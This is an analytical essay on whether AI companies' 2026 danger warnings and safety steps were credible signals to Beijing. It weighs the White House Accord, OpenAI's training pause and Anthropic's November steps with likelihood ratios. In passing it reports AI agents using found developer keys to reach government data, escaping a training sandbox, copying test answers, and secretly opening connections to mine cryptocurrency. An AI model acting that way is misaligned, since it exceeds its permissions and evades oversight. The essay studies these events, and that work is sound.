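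Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with Amodei within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Altman and Musk compete with Amodei, so they were unlikely to welcome a plan that helped only Anthropic. But every American laboratory gains if Chinese ones slow down, and an executive can agree that everyone should slow down without committing to anything. Huang's dissent was as predictable as their agreement, because he sells the chips that AI companies train on.

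On 13 September President Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who describe things that will not happen. China's foreign ministry gave its "fearmongering" reply the next day. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The main difference is that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Neither text mentions a limit on the technology.

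Trump had not changed his view of the danger. After the summit, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", explaining, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

### An accord that everyone could sign

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

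The accord is almost no evidence of danger, because people with opposite beliefs signed it. Amodei signed and called it "a start". Huang, who had rejected the slowdown, also signed, as did a president who thought the fears were overblown. This is pooling, which a foreign government can recognize without a formal model.

With congressional elections five weeks away, Trump also had a domestic reason to sign. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), cites a poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI down. By signing an accord that promised audits while backing the rapid building of data centers, Trump could address that worry with little burden on the industry.

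The accord could still produce evidence later if the outside evaluators publish findings that a receiver can weigh. The signatures made such findings only a little more likely.

### OpenAI's pause and OpenAI's proposal

On 25 September, four days before the accord, OpenAI had taken a more costly step. It disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, Condon reports, they found developer keys and used them to reach data at the Department of Education, though the data turned out to be public. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours after the disclosure, the company paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months and said it would resume "only when we are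 confident that we have additional safeguards".

A pause with a named trigger is better evidence than one without, because outsiders can ask about the trigger. But accounts of what triggered OpenAI's pause do not quite match. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) connects it with an agent that escaped a training sandbox. That escape and the trigger given elsewhere may both have contributed, but a receiver would want to know which finding led OpenAI to stop, and what it then saw that allowed it to start again.

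OpenAI later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but no outsider has put a figure on it. A company that wasn't worried about AI danger might also have paused after its agents probed government websites, if only to calm regulators and customers. The chance of that may be around one half.

Altman made another apparent sacrifice the same month by saying that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu adds that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much privately gives up little by delaying a public offering.

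On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring AI's ability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki had put the idea forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported at the time in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

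Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it. Taken literally, that is a promise to give up the company's main product, which no insincere sender would want to keep. But Constantin points out that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for a laboratory that broke the rules. Without a number, the limit excludes no model that OpenAI plans to train, so a company could make the proposal just as easily whether or not it was worried. The proposal will be evidence of real concern only if OpenAI specifies a number and that number restricts what it would otherwise train.

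### What Anthropic did on 30 November

Amodei published his sequel on the same day. It set out five principles for American legislation and announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Parekh gives the fullest list:

- Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, from November to January at the earliest.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved.
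- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work could still use it.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.
- It put its most sensitive models on restricted computers and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

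News reports did not distinguish between these steps. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) led with the delay, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the halt to releases. The difference matters to a rival because a company that postpones training falls behind in what it can build, while one that only postpones release can keep using its best models internally.

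#### How much the delay cost

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He argued that the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. By those figures, six weeks is 12% to 23% of the American lead over China.

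The real loss is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how far each step would postpone dangerous capabilities. For the pretraining delay, the median estimate was two to three days, less than 2% of a six-month lead, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the later training run can use what the researchers learn.

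The 14-day wait has a larger effect in this model. If Anthropic kept to it from now on, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In a scathing response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of models before humans lose control. A 14-day wait for each gives a longer total delay of 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate.

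Both critics are mainly asking how much safer the steps make the world. A receiver that wants to know what Anthropic believes has to ask what an unworried Anthropic would have lost by taking them. Moving more than 100 skilled people away from the teams that build the product may do little to postpone a catastrophe, but a company that saw no danger would be reluctant to do it. The security repairs may be very useful, but they are weaker evidence of worry because any company with valuable secrets would want them.

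Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A skeptic could conclude that the delay cost less than nothing. However, Amodei could not be sure beforehand how investors would react, less than two weeks after the company went public. One morning's trading is also hard to interpret, since the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. The rise does suggest that investors will not punish Anthropic for talking about danger, so they provide little of the discipline that a second audience can impose. The company's leaked prospectus had already told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". (That sentence is weak evidence too, because a company selling shares can face lawsuits over risks it leaves out and has little to fear from listing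 too many.)

There were other reasons to slow down. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. An unworried chief executive might have made some concessions just to keep employees from leaving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice.

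Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, so a foreign government has no failed test it could repeat to check the warning. The delay is evidence only of Anthropic's general level of worry, which was already well known.

#### Who could check, and what came with it

Outsiders will notice if Anthropic releases a new model, but they cannot see when a training run begins or which model its researchers are using on the ninth day after training. The embedded evaluators could see both, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun to work with them. The first step of the September plan is therefore worth more combined with the later steps than it was alone, although Beijing would have to rely on evaluators it did not help choose. Parekh also notes that Amodei described the steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

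The sequel again came with demands that favor the sender. Amodei supported the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as part of his case for restraining China by other means. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to a Reuters report that Chen cites, Amodei had said in September that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead.

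These demands predate the warning. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Three months earlier, the company had stopped serving firms with majority Chinese ownership. In a policy paper on the state of the competition in 2028, Anthropic urged tighter controls on computing power for Chinese laboratories and described a limited time to "lock in" the democratic lead. Anthropic would evidently have asked for export controls in the autumn of 2026 whatever it had learned that summer, so Beijing can treat the demand as a constant, but the company had now begun to restrain itself as well.

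Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Beijing would therefore be wrong to read his steps as a sign that he thinks disaster is nearly certain. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the risk. He thinks that making it very low requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate.

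### Companies at odds with their president

A Chinese analyst who treats "the Americans" as one sender will find the autumn's messages incoherent. The messages are easier to interpret if the analyst treats the companies and the government as separate senders, whose disagreement is also informative.

Suppose Beijing sees a 30% chance that the warnings are part of a coordinated American campaign to slow China down. In such a campaign, the president would probably support the warnings, or at least keep quiet. Suppose also that the chance he would publicly dismiss them is 10% if there is a campaign and 80% if there is not. His dismissal then lowers the probability of a campaign from 30% to about 5%. This makes the suspicion that should worry a foreign ministry most much less likely to be true, though Amodei could still have private commercial motives.

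The contradiction between the companies' warnings and the government's policy would work poorly as a deliberate deception. A skeptic could argue that the companies are frightening China into slowing down while the government races ahead. But China has less reason to slow down when the American president announces that the United States will not, and anyone who planned the deception would know that.

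Trump's dismissal of the danger is weak evidence against it. He wants to win what he calls a race, so he would probably dismiss the alarm whether or not the danger is real. If he would do so 95% of the time when there is no danger and 90% of the time when there is, his dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and barely lowers anyone's estimate. His agreement to an incident channel is a little more informative because it goes against his inclination. But a channel requires little sacrifice, and it is useful even to a president who fears only that one side will mistake the other's runaway software for a deliberate attack.

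The disagreement also affects what a convinced receiver should do. If the United States carries on, China averts less harm by holding back, so it would need to be surer of the danger before doing so. Trump's contradiction can therefore make Amodei more believable while giving China less reason to do what Amodei asks.

### The signals weighed

Let D be the claim that leading AI systems could escape human control within a few years and do great damage. The table uses the less reliable methods from the earlier example about sincerity, which find a danger in 80% of cases where there is one and 40% of cases where there is none. This seems fair for companies whose leaders expected danger before they had much evidence. If m is the chance that an unworried sender would have acted in the same way, the likelihood ratio is

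(0.8 + 0.2m) / (0.4 + 0.6m),

which can never exceed 2. The values of m are judgments, and a reader who disagrees with one can put in another. Trump's dismissal is a reassurance and has the ratio calculated above.

| Signal | m | Cost to an unworried sender | Who could check it | Demand that favors the sender | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | 0.8 | Very low | Nobody, as to his motives | Yes, export controls and a lasting lead | 1.1 |
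| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | 0.6 | Some loss of secrecy | The evaluators | Asks governments to bind rivals too | 1.2 |
| Agreement by Altman and Musk | 0.9 | None until others act | Nobody | Everyone slows down | 1.0 |
| Trump's dismissal | – | None | Nobody | No | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's training pause | 0.5 | Moderate, size unknown | OpenAI only | No | 1.3 |
| White House Accord | 1.0 | Very low | Auditors, later | No | 1.0 |
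| Anthropic's November steps, together | 0.3 | Moderate | Partly the public, partly the evaluators | Yes, three export-control bills | 1.5 |
| Altman–Brockman proposal | 0.9 | None without a number | Nobody yet | Asks rivals to accept shared limits | 1.0 |

The receiver should not multiply all the likelihood ratios in the column together, because Anthropic's three entries express one company's judgment. Their combined ratio is hardly more than the 1.5 for the November steps alone. Including OpenAI's pause brings the total to about 2, which raises a prior of 10% to 18%. Even a ratio of 2 is too high for a receiver that has already updated on the summer's incidents, because both companies were partly reacting to those incidents.

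The incidents can shift a skeptic's beliefs more than any of these signals. By the earlier estimates, the Hugging Face attack had a likelihood ratio between 1.6 and 4.75. Chinese scholars who ask for proof rather than appeals are therefore right to do so, as long as they do not require a catastrophe as proof.

### What Beijing said

According to Chen, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was answering Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Guo said that fearmongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI. He did not deny that AI is dangerous or say that it was easy to control.

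Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that Washington's preoccupation with containing China risked pushing safety and long-term risks aside. Xin was complaining that Americans worry too little about the danger. Xin also said that governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages. Anthropic had described what it wanted in nearly the same words, which gives Xin's suspicion some support, even if an American may find it unfair.

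Eric Xu's remark that Huawei might not yet be advanced enough to encounter such risks is also compatible with believing the warnings, since it places the danger at the frontier, where the Americans say they found it. The inference that Chinese developers might need to speed up to encounter the risks is more awkward, because a warning that led them to do so would have the opposite effect from the one its sender asked for.

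Two signals from November are harder to weigh. In the middle of the month an article on AI appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, and there was talk of "joint guardrails" after the APEC meeting of Pacific leaders. Qiushi is written largely for party officials, so an article there is a better guide to what the leadership wants its own people to think than a statement for foreign reporters. But it is a statement of policy, not a finding about AI systems. "Guardrails" can mean many things, and a government can endorse them without accepting the warning. In September Trump promised guardrails while insisting that the feared scenarios would not happen.

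### Whether the warnings changed Chinese beliefs

The argument that the warnings had an effect rests on their timing. Within two weeks of Amodei's essay, China had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, and further official statements followed in November. But governments prepare state visits well in advance, and this one began only eleven days after the essay appeared. The July attack had also given both sides a reason to want a channel, regardless of the essay. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

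A better test compares what Chinese institutions said before and after the warnings. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. It listed the possibility that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Version 3.0 continues this series, so its release in 2026 is poor evidence that an American essay persuaded anyone. Xi's statement in Washington that AI must remain under human control repeated what he had said in Shanghai in July. If the probability that he would say it was 95% if he had been persuaded and 90% if he had not, the likelihood ratio for persuasion is less than 1.1.

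China also had incidents of its own. Kimi K3 took test answers from the internet in August. Several months earlier, researchers connected with Alibaba had reported that an agent they were training had, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. They found this in their own logs, so the evidence did not depend on Americans. A Chinese official who became more worried during 2026 might have learned more from those logs than from Amodei's warnings.

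The record therefore best supports the view that Beijing had its own concerns. That view also explains why Chinese officials could reject Amodei's remedy and talk about risk in the same week.

The third view, that little has changed, is mostly about policy. Neither government has agreed to slow anything down, the American export controls remain, and in December Gao Wen still put development first. But beliefs could have changed even though policy did not. A Chinese leader whose threshold for changing policy was 50% could have moved from 10% to 18% over the autumn and still done exactly what China did. Public statements would not reveal such a change, because a government that had privately come to agree with an American warning would have good reason not to admit it during a dispute over chips.

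Some Chinese actions would distinguish the three views better. If American evidence had persuaded Beijing, Chinese regulators would probably cite it, order Chinese laboratories to repeat the tests, or restrict the use of AI systems to build their successors, the specific danger Amodei named. Another general call for human control would be about equally likely under all three views.
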